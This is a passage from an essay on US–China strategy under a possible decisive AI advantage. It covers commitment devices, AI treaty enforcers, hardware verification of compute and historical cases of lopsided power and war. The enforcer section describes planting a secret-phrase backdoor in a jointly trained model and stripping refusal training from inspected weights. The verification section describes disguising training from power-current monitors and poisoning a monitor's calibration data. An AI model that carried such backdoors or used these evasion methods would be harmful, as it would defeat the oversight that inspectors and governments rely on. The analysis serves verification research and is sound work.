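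Patell and Guest also describe three more speculative mechanisms. In an *escrow* arrangement, a third party holds an asset that its owner forfeits by breaking an agreement. For example, the United States could place many AI chips in a country it does not control and use them remotely. If it attacked China, the host could seize or destroy them. An aggressive government could wait to get an ordinary deposit of money back and then attack, but the chips could stay abroad indefinitely and remain useful.

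The chips on deposit would have to be worth more to the United States than domination, and a deposit that large might be politically impossible. It would also have to grow as AI made the country richer. An aggressive American government might also take the chips back by force. The host could prevent that by destroying them as soon as an attack on China began, so the United States would have to strike both countries at once to recover them. But a small neutral country might not dare to punish the most powerful state in the world on China's behalf. Washington is also moving away from such an arrangement, since its November 2026 rule tightened American control over chips in foreign data centres.

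An *active shield*, which Drexler described in 1987, is a weapon with built-in limits on its offensive use. It might unlock only when its sensors detect an enemy attack, or switch itself off on entering foreign airspace. Nuclear weapons already have locks to stop individuals from using them without authorisation, but an active shield's limits would have to restrain the government that owns it. China would need to know that nobody could remove the limits, and that the United States did not have enough ordinary weapons for a first strike.

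Both governments would have reasons to deceive the sensors. The United States could fake an attack to unlock its weapons, and China could disguise a real attack to keep them locked. Each might argue for rules that it secretly knew how to evade. A geographical limit is simpler because the weapon only has to determine its own location. However, a missile that can never enter Chinese airspace cannot retaliate against China, so this limit suits interceptors better than nuclear missiles.

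Under *automatic degradation*, the United States would harm itself by breaking its promise. For example, a device might cut the power to important military data centres if it detected an American first strike. The "snapback" rule in the 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran worked similarly. Once a party reported serious non-compliance, United Nations sanctions would return unless the Security Council voted to keep them suspended. The Council had a chance to intervene, but a switch that nobody could stop might disable American defences by mistake, and an enemy would have a strong incentive to trigger it with false evidence. Letting officials override the switch could reduce these risks, but then it would reassure nobody. Patell and Guest think it very unlikely that the United States would accept any of these mechanisms today.

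### Why uncertainty makes restraint easier

If China were sure that the United States would gain a decisive advantage and want to use it, a credible promise would be very hard to make. Patell and Guest think it might still be possible with enormous political effort and technical breakthroughs. Real governments will probably be much less certain. China may doubt that such an advantage is possible, or that the United States is about to get it or would use it for conquest.

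In the earlier example, China waits if it thinks the chance of being trampled is no more than 30 per cent. If it is certain that the United States will gain the advantage, American promises have to lower the chance of aggression to 30 per cent. Suppose instead that China sees only a 70 per cent chance that the advantage is possible and, if it is, a 70 per cent chance that the United States would get it. The chance of an American advantage is then 49 per cent, and China would wait even if it thought the United States was 61 per cent likely to abuse that advantage.

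China might also expect to catch up, so a promise that could not last for ever might still protect it for long enough. If each later administration has a 10 per cent chance of turning aggressive, but China needs protection during only two of them, the combined risk is 19 per cent.

This is the most useful part of Patell and Guest's argument, but they acknowledge that new rules for AI-derived weapons could suggest that such weapons are close. Suppose China puts the chance of an American advantage at 49 per cent and the chance that America would abuse it at 60 per cent, for a total risk of 29 per cent. America then adopts new safeguards. China lowers its estimate of the chance of abuse to 45 per cent, but now thinks the advantage is 70 per cent likely to arrive. The total risk rises to almost 32 per cent, which is enough to start a war in this example. Washington would do better to adopt such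 rules early, while they still look like ordinary caution.

### AI as a treaty enforcer

Under Shlegeris's proposal, AI systems would enforce a deal between great powers, so the parties would have to trust a machine rather than a government. They could try to establish that trust by building the machine together, inspecting each other's systems or keeping an AI enforcer in joint custody.

If American and Chinese engineers trained an enforcer together, they would have to show that the agreed code and data, and nothing else, had produced it. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to check this. The developers keep records of the training, and trusted computers repeat parts of it to see whether the results match. The method is unfinished because researchers still need reliable ways to detect code and data designed to fool it.

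Even a perfect match would not rule out a trap in the agreed materials. One side might have slipped in examples that taught the model to change sides when it received a secret phrase. There are about 2 × 10²⁸ possible strings of 20 letters, so a tester who tried a billion every second would need more than 600 billion years to try them all. Engineers would have to look for the trap in the data or inside the model, and they cannot yet do this well enough to be sure of finding it. They would also need to know that the enforcer would keep obeying the treaty once it controlled real weapons, and no laboratory test can fully reproduce that situation.

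Mutual inspection would let each country keep its own AI while the other examined the weights. Inspectors can identify a file by computing a short digital fingerprint, which would almost certainly change if anyone altered a single weight. They also have to know that the country is running that file and what the AI will do. Chips could report which file they are running, but the inspectors would then have to trust the chips and everyone who made them.

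Handing over the weights for inspection would also give a rival the AI itself. Patell and Guest note that anyone who has a model's weights can cheaply undo the training that makes it refuse requests. A model's owner could therefore remove its refusal to help with conquest soon after an inspector had confirmed it. Baker and colleagues suggest small computing clusters that both sides guard, where inspectors could run agreed tests without taking the model away. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) outlines a device that would record a cluster's data traffic for both sides to check later. Such a device could help show which model a declared cluster had used, but not whether the country also had an undeclared one.

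Joint custody would place the enforcer at a site that neither country controlled alone. The parties would have to be confident that nobody could seize the site, enter the system through a hidden weakness or run a different version elsewhere. Baker and colleagues recommend requiring several parties to approve any enforcement action. But with only two parties, a country that broke the treaty could veto its own punishment. Three custodians deciding by majority would avoid this, but any two could combine against the third. Guards and shared locks are familiar technology, so the building may be the easiest part to secure. A state that already had a decisive advantage could still overrun it, so joint custody has to start before any state gains one.

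### Checking what computers are doing

Baker and colleagues divide verification into checking the computers a country declares and making sure it has no others. They describe six largely independent sources of evidence: security features in the chips, taps on the data passing between them, external sensors, whistleblowers, interviews with staff, and ordinary spying. If three of these each had an even chance of catching a violation, the violation would escape all three one time in eight. States could start using whistleblowers and interviews fairly soon, though nobody knows how well they would work against a determined government. States will probably be able to evade the technical methods until researchers make substantial progress.

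Some of that progress came from experiments. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, clamped a probe around the power cables of an Nvidia H200 chip. From five seconds of current readings, their software could tell with 97 per cent accuracy whether the chip was training an AI model, running one or doing something else. They then tried to disguise training. The best disguise made small updates to part of a model between long stretches of ordinary use. Software that had not seen this disguise before detected it only 48 to 88 per cent of the time. Also checking for a brief dip in power during each update raised the figure to at least 98 per cent. The disguises they tested also slowed training by 28 to 69 per cent.

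Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, took a different approach on the same type of chip. The monitor learned what permitted work looked like and raised an alarm at anything else, so it didn't need examples of cheating. It caught all 188 episodes of training hidden among ordinary use, typically within three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours.

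At that rate, a data centre with 100,000 chips would produce about 11,000 false alarms an hour. One alarm is too few to establish a rate, however. Inspectors could also combine readings from many chips, since a large training run uses thousands at once. But each experiment covered only one chip, and Kimpson's AI model was tiny by current standards.

Kimpson also found a way to defeat the monitor, which set its alarm threshold using 340 short recordings of permitted work. When 18 recordings of training contaminated that set, the monitor stopped detecting one form of hidden training altogether, while raising no alarms on permitted work. Inspectors who tested it with openly declared training would have seen it work almost perfectly. Inspectors would therefore need to control the chip during the original recordings to trust the monitor's later reports.

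These methods are much better suited to limits on training than to a promise of restraint. A country that already had a superintelligent model would not need to train anything to overpower its rivals. It could ask the model to plan the campaign, and the electrical current the model drew might look much like that of any other model answering questions.

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) finds a similar gap across the field. The mechanisms best suited to a treaty mostly need more research or remain speculative, while those ready for use have limited value for treaties. Scher and Thiergart (2024) are more hopeful in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, because physical inspections of data centres can often replace missing technology.

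Governments may be unwilling to give inspectors the access they would need to verify limits on AI. In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe argue that AI falls into a "dead zone" for arms control. An inspector at a nuclear power plant learns little about the country's conventional forces, but civilian and military AI are so closely connected that someone inspecting AI might learn a great deal about both the army and the economy.

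Vaynman and Volpe want the leading states and companies to make military AI easier to tell apart from civilian AI, for example by requiring it to use distinct hardware or carry a marker. They compare this to rockets in the Cold War. In the 1960s the superpowers deployed space launchers and long-range missiles in much the same way, but by the 1970s they had put the missiles in hardened underground silos and kept the launchers above ground, so observers could distinguish them. A marker on military AI would be less reliable, because a government planning a surprise attack could leave it off.

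### Finding hidden data centres

Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, compare eight proposals for controlling dangerous AI and conclude that undeclared computing is the weakest point. New chips are fairly easy to track because only a handful of companies can make them, but existing chips are harder to track. Researchers have traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten expect investigators could trace many of the others, but that about a million might remain unaccounted for.

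Satellites can usually spot a data centre with the capacity of 10,000 H100s by its cooling equipment. The cooling equipment for 1,000 H100s looks like something a hospital or hotel might have, and 100 chips fit in a 12-metre container.

Some proposed agreements would prohibit training runs above a certain number of calculations. The strictest limit Koopmanschap and Barten list is 10²⁴, and others are 10²⁵ and 10²⁷. The table shows roughly how long a hidden site would take to reach each limit, assuming each chip does 4 × 10¹⁴ useful calculations per second.

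| Size in H100s | Chance of discovery | Time to 10²⁴ | Time to 10²⁵ | Time to 10²⁷ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | Very poor | 10 months | 8 years | 800 years |
| 1,000 | Poor | 1 month | 10 months | 80 years |
| 10,000 | Good, unless concealed | 3 days | 1 month | 8 years |
| 100,000 | Good, and hard to conceal | 7 hours | 3 days | 10 months |

Inspectors might therefore enforce the loosest limit quite well but have little hope of enforcing the strictest one by satellite alone. Better algorithms keep reducing the computing power needed for a given ability, so a limit that is safe today may have to become stricter later. Koopmanschap and Barten base the 10,000-chip figure on a single public study, and intelligence agencies may be able to find smaller sites.

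### Mutual restraint

Mazarr proposes a strategy that relies less on verification. The United States and China would formally promise not to attack each other's AI projects, whereas MAIM relies on the threat of such attacks. They would share some information, cooperate against dangers such as AI-assisted bioterrorism, and avoid using new capabilities to subjugate others. Each would watch the other's progress closely and try not to fall decisively behind. Mazarr emphasizes resilience most. Both countries would disperse and protect their AI systems, strengthen essential services, and preserve enough ways to retaliate that neither could expect to get away with an attack.

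This strategy assumes that superintelligence will arrive gradually and unevenly. An AI might excel at programming years before it transformed biology or weapons production, so no single breakthrough would let one country dominate the other. Fearon's model supports part of this reasoning, since compensation remains possible when power shifts gradually.

If Mazarr is wrong about the pace, keeping the promise not to attack would require China to wait when waiting was most dangerous. METR's finding that Anthropic's progress has roughly doubled in speed makes gradual change a less safe assumption, though it does not show that a sudden leap is coming. The strategy also depends on China staying reasonably close, but American chip controls aim to hold it back.

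### AGI Rideout

Under the *AGI Rideout* strategy, which Frelinger and Mueller published in April 2026, the United States would rely on its own defences and a resilient AI industry, so it would not have to trust anyone. It would neither race to reach AGI first nor try to slow progress. Frelinger and Mueller drew on the Cold War developments that made the nuclear rivalry more stable. Their aim is to avoid disaster on the way to AGI and keep as many options as possible open afterwards.

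This works only if defences keep up with AI-enabled attacks, or at least hold out long enough for the country to respond. That is plausible if Fearon is right about nuclear forces, but much less so if a rival's AI can find new weaknesses faster than engineers can repair them. The preparations would also be expensive, and private companies might resist measures that slowed them down.

Resilience can also make promises harder to believe. In his earlier chapter for Kreps and colleagues, Mueller observes that a country can reassure a rival by remaining vulnerable to punishment, but only if the rival can do enough damage to deter that country from misbehaving. A well-protected American AI industry would leave China with fewer ways to punish a broken American promise. Chips in escrow would give it another way. Mueller replies that most protective measures add little to a country's ability to attack.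 If China took the same precautions, both countries might be safer without having to rely on each other's promises.

### Agreeing not to build superintelligence

If no country built superintelligence, nobody would have to trust a promise about how its owner would use it. An agreement not to build it works best if governments share the view in Tegmark's *The Hopium Wars* that both sides lose a race to build AI they cannot control. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) models the competition as a series of games, in which adding shared dangers, such as misuse and loss of control, could create conditions for cooperation.

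How much verification such an agreement needs depends on how dangerous each government thinks superintelligence is. Suppose a government values sole possession at 100 and a loss of control at −1,000. It would keep to the agreement without any inspections if it put the chance of losing control above about 9 per cent. If it put the chance at 5 per cent, it would expect to gain 45 by cheating undetected. But if discovery would end the project and leave the government with a loss of 50, a chance of detection of about 47 per cent would be enough to deter it.

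Inspections can therefore be imperfect, but they have to work against the government least worried about the technology, which would also be the most likely to hide chips. Aschenbrenner's objection to early treaties applies here, since a small secret project could be decisive if everyone else had stopped.

Koopmanschap and Barten leave open what should happen after inspectors find a violation. If the agreement had worked until then, at least no country would have a decisive advantage yet, so the others could still impose sanctions or threaten force. They would have to act before the violator's secret project succeeded.

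## What history shows about lopsided power and war

No state has ever held a decisive strategic advantage over all the others, so we can't count how often one leads to war. But many countries have been far stronger than their neighbours, some have lost their lead to a rival, and for four years only the United States had the atomic bomb. If a large lead makes rivals settle, very unequal states should fight less often than equal ones, and threats from strong states should usually work. If an approaching lead provokes attacks, some declining states should have attacked while they still could.

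### Whether unequal states fight less often

On one traditional view, peace is safest when rivals are about equally strong, because a state without an equal will impose its will on the rest. The political scientist A. F. K. Organski argued the opposite in 1958. In his *power transition theory*, the strongest state arranges international affairs to suit itself, and weaker states accept this because they have no choice. War becomes likely when a dissatisfied challenger becomes equally strong.

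Organski and Jacek Kugler tested the theory in *The War Ledger* (1980) by comparing the national output of leading powers in 20 cases, each covering about 20 years. In ten cases, a challenger had caught up with its rival and was overtaking it. Five of those ended in a major war, and none of the other ten did. This suggests that an American lead that kept China from catching up would make war less likely, but five wars is a small sample.

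Later research used far more cases. *Dangerous Dyads* (Bremer, 1992) examined all pairs of states from 1816 to 1965 and ranked six conditions that made war more likely. From most to least important, they were being neighbours, having no alliance, lacking an advanced economy, lacking democracy, having no overwhelming difference in power, and including a major power. An overwhelming American lead over China would therefore change only the fifth condition. The ranking may not be reliable, though. *Dangerous Dyads Revisited* (Buhaug, 2005) returned to Bremer's analysis because two states at peace one year are likely to be at peace the next, so each year is not independent evidence. It concluded that democracies might not be so peaceful after all.

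Equal power might also have little to do with causing wars. New states often appear in clusters, for instance when an empire breaks up, so neighbours tend to start with similar resources and may have unsettled borders. Gibler found in *State Development, Parity, and International Conflict* that differences in power between states then change little. When he took account of the conditions in which states were founded, the link between equal power and armed disputes from 1816 to 2001 disappeared. He found no link at all between equal power and war. This fits Fearon's bargaining model, in which relative power affects the terms of a settlement but not whether one exists.

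Miles Williams shows that the link between unequal power and conflict can depend on the question asked. In *The Balance of Power and War*, a chapter of an online textbook, he used records of armed confrontations from 1816 to 2014. The stronger of two states was more likely to start a confrontation, but confrontations were more likely between states with more equal power. Williams treats these results as contradictory and says he doesn't know why they differ.

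But both could be true. Suppose two equal states have ten confrontations in a thousand years, and each starts five. Two unequal states might have only eight, but the stronger might start six. A large lead would make conflict rarer, but the leader would still be the more likely attacker. Williams finds that relative power has a negligible effect. In his first model, a state ten times as strong as its rival has only about 21 per cent higher odds of starting a confrontation than an equal would. Being neighbours multiplies the odds by about 23.

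Most of these studies also measure power in ways that would not capture a lead in AI. Williams uses the standard index of national power, which averages a country's share of the world's military spending, soldiers, iron and steel production, energy use, total population and urban population. On that index, China overtook the United States in the 1990s, when few people thought China was the stronger country.

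### Whether strong states get their way by threats

Even if a lead doesn't make wars rarer in general, it could bring peace if other states did what the leader told them to. *Militarized Compellent Threats, 1918–2001* (Sechser 2011) collects 210 cases in which one state explicitly demanded that another change something, such as who controlled a territory, and threatened force if it refused. The target complied with the main demands in 87 of them.

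| Threats | Number | Full success |
|---|---|---|
| All | 210 | 41% |
| Threatener had the larger military budget | 163 | 36% |
| Threatener did not have the larger budget | 47 | 60% |
| Threatener had nuclear weapons and target did not | 33 | 18% |
| No such nuclear advantage | 177 | 46% |
| Threatener made a show of force | 162 | 50% |
| No show of force | 48 | 13% |

The stronger states did worse, and those with a nuclear advantage failed even more often. Only six threats succeeded when the threatener had nuclear weapons and the target did not. Sechser thinks the threatener could plausibly have been hinting at nuclear attack in just one of these, the Soviet threat to France during the Suez crisis of 1956.

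A critic on the political science blog Duck of Minerva objects that, taken at face value, these results make military weakness "a key asset in coercive diplomacy". A better explanation is that the data leave out the easiest victories, in which the weaker state gives way before it is threatened. Suppose a strong state has 100 disputes with weaker ones, and 60 of them give way as soon as they learn what it wants. It threatens the other 40, and 14 yield. Only 35 per cent of its threats succeeded, but it got its way in 74 of the 100 disputes. Strong states' threats may also fail more often because they demand more. Sechser warns that simple comparisons like these can't replace a fuller analysis, and notes another study's finding that states with nuclear superiority tend to win crises.

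Still, 104 of the threats that failed came from states with larger military budgets than their targets. In an earlier article, *Goliath's Curse*, Sechser (2010) argued that weak states resist partly because they fear yielding will bring further demands. Suppose a small state would lose 5 units of value by conceding and 30 by going to war. It should concede if the demand is the last one. If it expects seven such demands, it would lose 35 by yielding to them all, so it does better to fight now. The stronger state could avoid this by asking for less or offering something in return, but Sechser thinks military strength makes that state more likely to underestimate how much it needs to offer.

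Sechser's main example is Finland. In autumn 1939, the Soviet Union, which had more than 40 times as many people, demanded a naval base and land near Leningrad. It offered a larger but less valuable area in exchange. Finland refused, and the Soviet Union invaded. Finland lost the war and about a tenth of its territory but kept its independence. Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania had accepted Soviet bases that same autumn, and the Soviet Union annexed all three the following summer. Sechser (2022), in *Putin is discovering that overwhelming military power can be a curse*, saw the same pattern in Ukraine, where Russian threats failed and the defenders then fought much better than Russia expected.

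This reason for resisting may not apply if the lead is decisive. A small state fights over the first demand partly to show that it would also fight over the next one. If it knows that it will be helpless by then, a reputation for toughness won't protect it. It might give in, or attack before the lead is complete.

The size of the demand also matters. Phil Haun's *Coercion, Survival, and War* traces some failures to demands so severe that meeting them would threaten the target's survival. Great powers rarely threaten each other this way. Only 20 of the 242 pairings in Sechser's data are between major powers, so the data are a poor guide to how China would respond to an American ultimatum.

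Strength can also make a state's promises of restraint harder to believe. Cebul, Dafoe and Monteiro (2021) argue in *Coercion and the Credibility of Assurances* that a threat succeeds only if the target believes both that it will suffer if it refuses and that it will not suffer if it complies. Greater power makes the punishment more believable and the restraint less so. A survey experiment in which Americans considered an imaginary dispute with China supported this reasoning, though officials might react differently from the public. The paper concludes that powerful states have to build a reputation for restraint. Patell and Guest fear that such a reputation would matter less to a state that no longer needed anyone's cooperation.

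### A world with one great power

After the Soviet Union collapsed in 1991, the United States had no military equal. Political scientists call this *unipolarity*, and it is the nearest the modern world has come to the position that Aschenbrenner wants America to reach. In *The Stability of a Unipolar World* (1999), William Wohlforth argued that unipolarity would be durable and peaceful. He reasoned that no country could hope to win a contest for world leadership, so none would start one. The United States could also settle quarrels between other major powers, because everyone would know that the side it backed would win.

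In *Unrest Assured*, Monteiro agreed that unipolarity rules out war between great powers, but pointed out that this is true by definition when there is only one great power. He counted how often great powers had been at war with anyone.

| Period | Great powers | Share of years at war |
|---|---|---|
| 1816–1945 | Several | 18% |
| 1946–1989 | Two | 16% |
| 1990–2011 | One | 59% |

Monteiro attributes the increase to the lack of a rival great power. During the Cold War, a small state in trouble with Washington could turn to Moscow, and the danger of a wider war made both superpowers careful. After 1991 such a state had no protector. If it feared the United States, it might try to build up its own forces, perhaps with nuclear weapons, and the United States might attack to stop it. Monteiro also thinks the dominant power could tire of policing the world, and other major powers might then fight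 each other.

Wohlforth (2012), in *Article Review 17*, replied that the years since 1990 had been the most peaceful on record by almost any other measure, including the number of wars and an individual's risk of dying in one. He called Monteiro's statistic a convoluted way to say "Iraq and Afghanistan", and the arithmetic supports him. The 59 per cent comes from 13 years of war in one country's 22-year record. Without Iraq and Afghanistan, only two war years would remain, or 9 per cent of the record.

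Monteiro's explanation could be right even though his numbers are weak. A dominant United States invaded countries that had no great power to protect them. But it is hard to know how much American dominance contributed to peace among the great powers, because war between them had already been declining for centuries. According to *The Past and Future of War*, the great powers were at war 95 per cent of the time in the sixteenth and seventeenth centuries, 71 per cent in the eighteenth, and 29 per cent between 1815 and 1914. The two world wars interrupted the decline, but the United States and the Soviet Union then avoided fighting each other directly for more than 40 years while neither dominated the world.

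Even America's lead in the 1990s was far from decisive. Monteiro's theory excludes any state strong enough to control every other state's foreign policy. He also says China, Russia and even North Korea could deter the United States, because they had nuclear weapons. A state that could overcome those weapons would face far fewer limits than the United States did in 2003.

### Whether states attack rising rivals

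The best-known evidence for preventive war is Graham Allison's list of 16 cases of the Thucydides trap from the past 500 years. Twelve ended in war. The exceptions were Portugal and Spain in the late fifteenth century, Britain and the United States in the early twentieth, the Cold War, and the rise of Germany within Europe since 1990.

The political scientist Joseph Nye objected in 2017 that it is unclear what Allison should count as a case. Britain let Prussia unite Germany in 1871 and then fought Germany in 1914, which could count as one case that ended in war or as two cases, only one of which did. Allison chose his 16 cases by judgement, and historians are more likely to notice a rivalry that ended in war. Even if the cases were a random sample, the true rate of war could be anywhere from about 48 to 93 per cent.

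The count also combines wars that started for different reasons. Some German generals favoured a preventive war in 1914 because they expected Russia's army to become too strong for them by about 1917. But in several of Allison's cases the rising power struck first, as Japan did against Russia in 1904.

Japan's attack on the United States in 1941 has more in common with the AI case. The American economy was more than five times as large as Japan's, and a huge shipbuilding programme was about to leave the Japanese navy far behind. In the summer of 1941, the United States stopped selling Japan oil. Japan had bought most of its oil from America, and its reserves would last perhaps two years. Its leaders attacked although many of them doubted they could win a long war. Chinese officials might see American chip controls much as Japan's leaders saw the oil embargo. But Japan was already trying to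 conquer China, and its navy could not have fought without oil, whereas China's armed forces can fight without the latest AI chips. Japan in 1941 also did not have to worry about nuclear retaliation.

Other declining powers retreated. Britain gave way to the United States in disputes over Venezuela, the Panama Canal and the Alaskan border, partly because it was more worried about Germany. Between 1989 and 1991, the Soviet Union gave up control of Eastern Europe and then broke up, without attacking anyone to save its position. Its nuclear arsenal probably made this easier, since its leaders could give up territory without fearing an invasion. Russian officials have since complained that NATO's expansion broke assurances from 1990, but Western governments deny making any such promise. A weaker state that settles with a dominant one could easily end up in a similar dispute over what was promised.

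Attacks on nuclear programmes are a more direct test, because the attacker is trying to stop a particular technology. *Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace* (Fuhrmann and Kreps, 2010) covers attacks that governments carried out or considered between 1941 and 2000. Governments were more likely to attack or consider attacking when they had fought the other state before, when that state was highly autocratic, and when the two had very different foreign policies. Those that felt threatened enough were willing to accept serious consequences.

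But no great power has attacked another's nuclear programme in peacetime to stop it from getting the bomb. American officials considered striking China's in 1963 and 1964 and raised the idea with Moscow, but President Johnson decided against it, and China tested its first bomb in October 1964. Soviet officials sounded out the Americans in 1969 about attacking China's nuclear sites, but the Soviet Union did not attack them either. Most attacks on nuclear programmes have been on weaker states that could not retaliate with nuclear weapons. Israel struck Iraq in 1981 and Syria in 2007, and Israel and the United States struck Iran in June 2025.

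These strikes did not always stop the target from trying again. After 1981, Iraq moved its nuclear work into secret and expanded it, from about 400 scientists to 7,000 by the political scientist Dan Reiter's account. The record suggests that governments are willing to attack a dangerous programme when they can get away with it. Fear of nuclear retaliation probably helps explain why the United States and the Soviet Union so often held back, and the same fear would apply to attacks on data centres.

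### The American nuclear monopoly

From August 1945 to August 1949, the United States was the only country with atomic bombs, and its government knew that the Soviet Union was trying to build them too. This is the closest historical case to a lead in superintelligence. The United States did not attack the Soviet Union and won few concessions from it.

The American atomic monopoly was weaker than it looked. The United States had only nine bombs in mid-1946, 13 a year later and about 50 in mid-1948. All were stored unassembled, and a team of 39 men needed two days to put one together. Only about 30 aircraft could carry them. The United States had also sent most of its soldiers home, while the Soviet army remained in central Europe. Monteiro does not count these years as unipolar, because Soviet superiority on land balanced American power.

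In May 1949 a group of American officers under General Hubert Harmon reported on what an atomic attack on the Soviet Union could achieve. They assumed that 133 bombs would hit 70 cities, and expected this to kill 2.7 million people and cut Soviet industrial capacity by 30 to 40 per cent. But the Soviet Union had lost about ten times as many people in the Second World War and kept fighting. The officers concluded that the attack would not make the country surrender or seriously hinder its army's advance into Western Europe.

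Several prominent people still favoured using the advantage while it lasted, including Bertrand Russell, who wanted to threaten war. General Leslie Groves, who had run the project that built the bomb, wrote that a "ruthlessly realistic" United States would destroy any unfriendly country's capacity to make atomic weapons. Winston Churchill wanted to confront Moscow before it had a bomb. Others continued to argue for using force after the monopoly ended. In 1950 the Air Force suspended General Orvil Anderson, the head of its war college, after he told a reporter that he could destroy the Soviet atomic sites in a week.

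President Truman rejected preventive war in a broadcast that September, calling it a weapon of dictators. NSC-68, the main American strategy paper of that year, argued that such a war would be repugnant to many Americans and that an atomic attack probably would not make the Soviet Union surrender. Both the moral and the practical objection weighed against war, so we can't tell which mattered more. Superintelligence might remove the practical objection and leave only the moral one.

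The early 1950s come closer to separating the two. By 1953 the United States had more than 1,000 nuclear weapons, while the Soviet Union had far fewer and no good way to deliver them to American cities. The following year, a study group working for the Joint Chiefs of Staff suggested deliberately bringing on a war before the Soviet threat grew. Eisenhower's government formally rejected preventive war. Pimpale's *Evaluating Decisive Strategic Advantage* quotes Eisenhower's objection to the number of deaths: "There just aren't enough bulldozers to scrape the bodies off the streets." But Europe was still exposed to the Soviet army, so Eisenhower never had the option of a safe victory.

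The Soviet Union conceded little while only the United States had atomic bombs. In 1946 it withdrew its troops from northern Iran and stopped pressing Turkey for bases, but American diplomacy and naval deployments may explain this as well as the bomb does. It tightened its control over Eastern Europe, supported a communist takeover in Czechoslovakia in 1948 and blockaded West Berlin that summer. The United States sent B-29 bombers to Britain during the blockade, but they were not equipped to carry atomic bombs. Stalin lifted the blockade in May 1949 after an airlift had kept the city supplied. The American monopoly didn't stop him from starting the crisis, though it may have discouraged him from shooting down the transport planes.

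The United States also offered to give up the bomb. Under the Baruch Plan of 1946, an international authority would have controlled dangerous nuclear work everywhere, and no country could have vetoed the punishment of a violator. But the United States would have kept its bombs until the controls were in place, so the Soviet Union would have had to stop its own programme and admit inspectors, then trust the Americans to disarm. The Soviet Union demanded that the United States destroy its bombs first, and the talks failed. Each government wanted the other to take the risk, and Patell and Guest describe the same difficulty with AI.

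American intelligence also misjudged how long the lead would last. In July 1949 the CIA thought mid-1953 was the most probable date for a Soviet bomb, but the Soviet Union tested one the next month. Spies had helped the Soviet program, as Aschenbrenner fears Chinese spies would help China. A president who had planned to use the monopoly in its expected last year would have missed the chance.

### Rivals that accepted a common government

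The American states were once rivals, and they chose to do something similar to great powers handing their weapons to an enforcer. In the 1780s they had separate militias, and settlers from Connecticut and Pennsylvania killed each other over land that both states claimed. Under the Constitution, which took effect in 1789, no state may keep troops in peacetime or go to war without the consent of Congress, unless an enemy invades or is about to.

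The small states had good reason to fear the large ones, since Virginia had more than ten times as many people as Delaware. The Constitution gave each state two senators and forbade any amendment that took away a state's equal vote without its consent. That promise has lasted more than two centuries. It was easier to believe because the small states would have votes in the government that had to keep it.

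The union also failed disastrously. In 1860 and 1861, eleven Southern states seceded because they expected a growing majority in the free states to restrict slavery and eventually end it. Lincoln promised not to interfere with slavery where it already existed, but Southern leaders did not trust the promise to last. This was the kind of commitment problem the union was supposed to prevent, and the original bargain had made it worse by protecting slavery. The war that followed killed at least 620,000 soldiers.

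The 1707 union of England and Scotland began with a more lopsided bargain. England had about five times as many people as Scotland, and in 1705 it threatened to block Scotland's main exports unless the Scots negotiated. Scotland still received seats in Parliament, access to English trade and a payment of almost £400,000, and it kept its own church and legal system, both of which still exist. This was much more than the tiny share that a simple bargaining model might predict. Scotland had something to offer despite being much weaker, because England was at war with France and did not want a hostile neighbour behind it. Many Scots opposed the union, and some joined armed risings in 1715 and 1745.

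In *Federalism* (1964), the political scientist William Riker argued that politicians form federations mainly to meet a military threat or to prepare for expansion. The Americans, for example, feared Britain and Spain. A union of all the great powers would have no outside enemy, unless governments came to see uncontrolled AI as one. The American states also shared a language and similar institutions, and their leaders had just fought a war together. The European Union brought together countries that had fought terrible wars against each other, but its members kept their own armies, and France kept its nuclear weapons. These unions show that rivals can give up the right to fight each other, but none included two nuclear powers that had planned for war against each other.

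### A larger and faster lead

The power transitions in Organski and Kugler's data took decades, and governments could follow them in published figures for steel or population. If AI shifted power in two or three years, preventive war would be more likely under Fearon's model than we would expect from those cases. The nuclear monopoly is the only one of these cases in which power shifted at a similar speed, and it ended before the leader had built enough weapons to make full use of it. A lead in AI might end the same way, unless AI also sped up weapons production.

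Leaders may also attack because they wrongly think their lead is decisive. Brookings' *Artificial intelligence, international security, and the risk of war* lists governments that expected new technology or an earlier success to bring a quick victory, including Germany in 1914 and 1941, the United States in Iraq in 2003 and Russia in Ukraine in 2022. These are selected examples, and quick victories do happen, as in the Gulf War. But a partial lead in AI could easily encourage the same mistake.

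Weisiger (2025), in *International Security and Artificial General Intelligence*, expects many of the old limits on military power to remain. Nuclear states have often struggled against enemies without nuclear weapons, and the United States failed to impose the government it wanted on Afghanistan despite a vast advantage in equipment. Weisiger thinks AI-written propaganda might even harden resistance to an occupier. However, the United States left Afghanistan partly because most Americans thought the war wasn't worth the lives and money it took. If machines did the fighting and policing, an occupier might lose so few soldiers and spend so little money that it never had to leave.

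Nineteenth-century Asia may be the best historical match for the size of the gap. China fought Britain from 1839 to 1842 and lost badly to steamships and modern guns. Japan's rulers knew about that defeat when an American squadron under Commodore Matthew Perry arrived in 1853 and demanded a treaty. They signed one the next year without a battle, much as Aschenbrenner would expect. The treaty opened two ports and led to further demands. By the end of 1858, the United States and four European powers had obtained more ports, control over Japan's tariffs and exemption from Japanese courts for their citizens.

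Japan could escape these terms because the leading countries competed with one another and sold it the technology it needed. It bought warships from Britain, hired foreign engineers, defeated Russia in 1905 and regained full control of its tariffs in 1911. If one state had a decisive strategic advantage in AI, it would have no competitors that could sell its rivals the technology they needed, and it could stop those rivals from building their own.

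## How the risks have been estimated and compared

The historical cases are too unlike a decisive AI lead for researchers to derive a probability of war or tyranny from them. Researchers have instead tried to assess the risks with personal estimates, mathematical models, crisis games, and arguments about what a race would involve.

### Multiplying personal estimates

Delaney divides the case for MAIM into three claims and estimates the probability of each. He gives a chance of about 70 per cent that China would expect to lose nearly all its power, 60 per cent that it would then delay American projects by at least six months, and 60 per cent that the United States would then back down. The chance of all three is 0.7 × 0.6 × 0.6, or about 25 per cent.

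Delaney describes this figure as the chance that MAIM slows AI development by six months or more. But the claim that China acts already includes that delay, so on his figures the chance that Chinese action causes one is 0.7 × 0.6, or 42 per cent. The 17-point difference is the chance that China attacks and the United States refuses to back down. That is the most dangerous outcome in the chain, though it need not mean a major war, because the United States might carry on in better-protected data centres.

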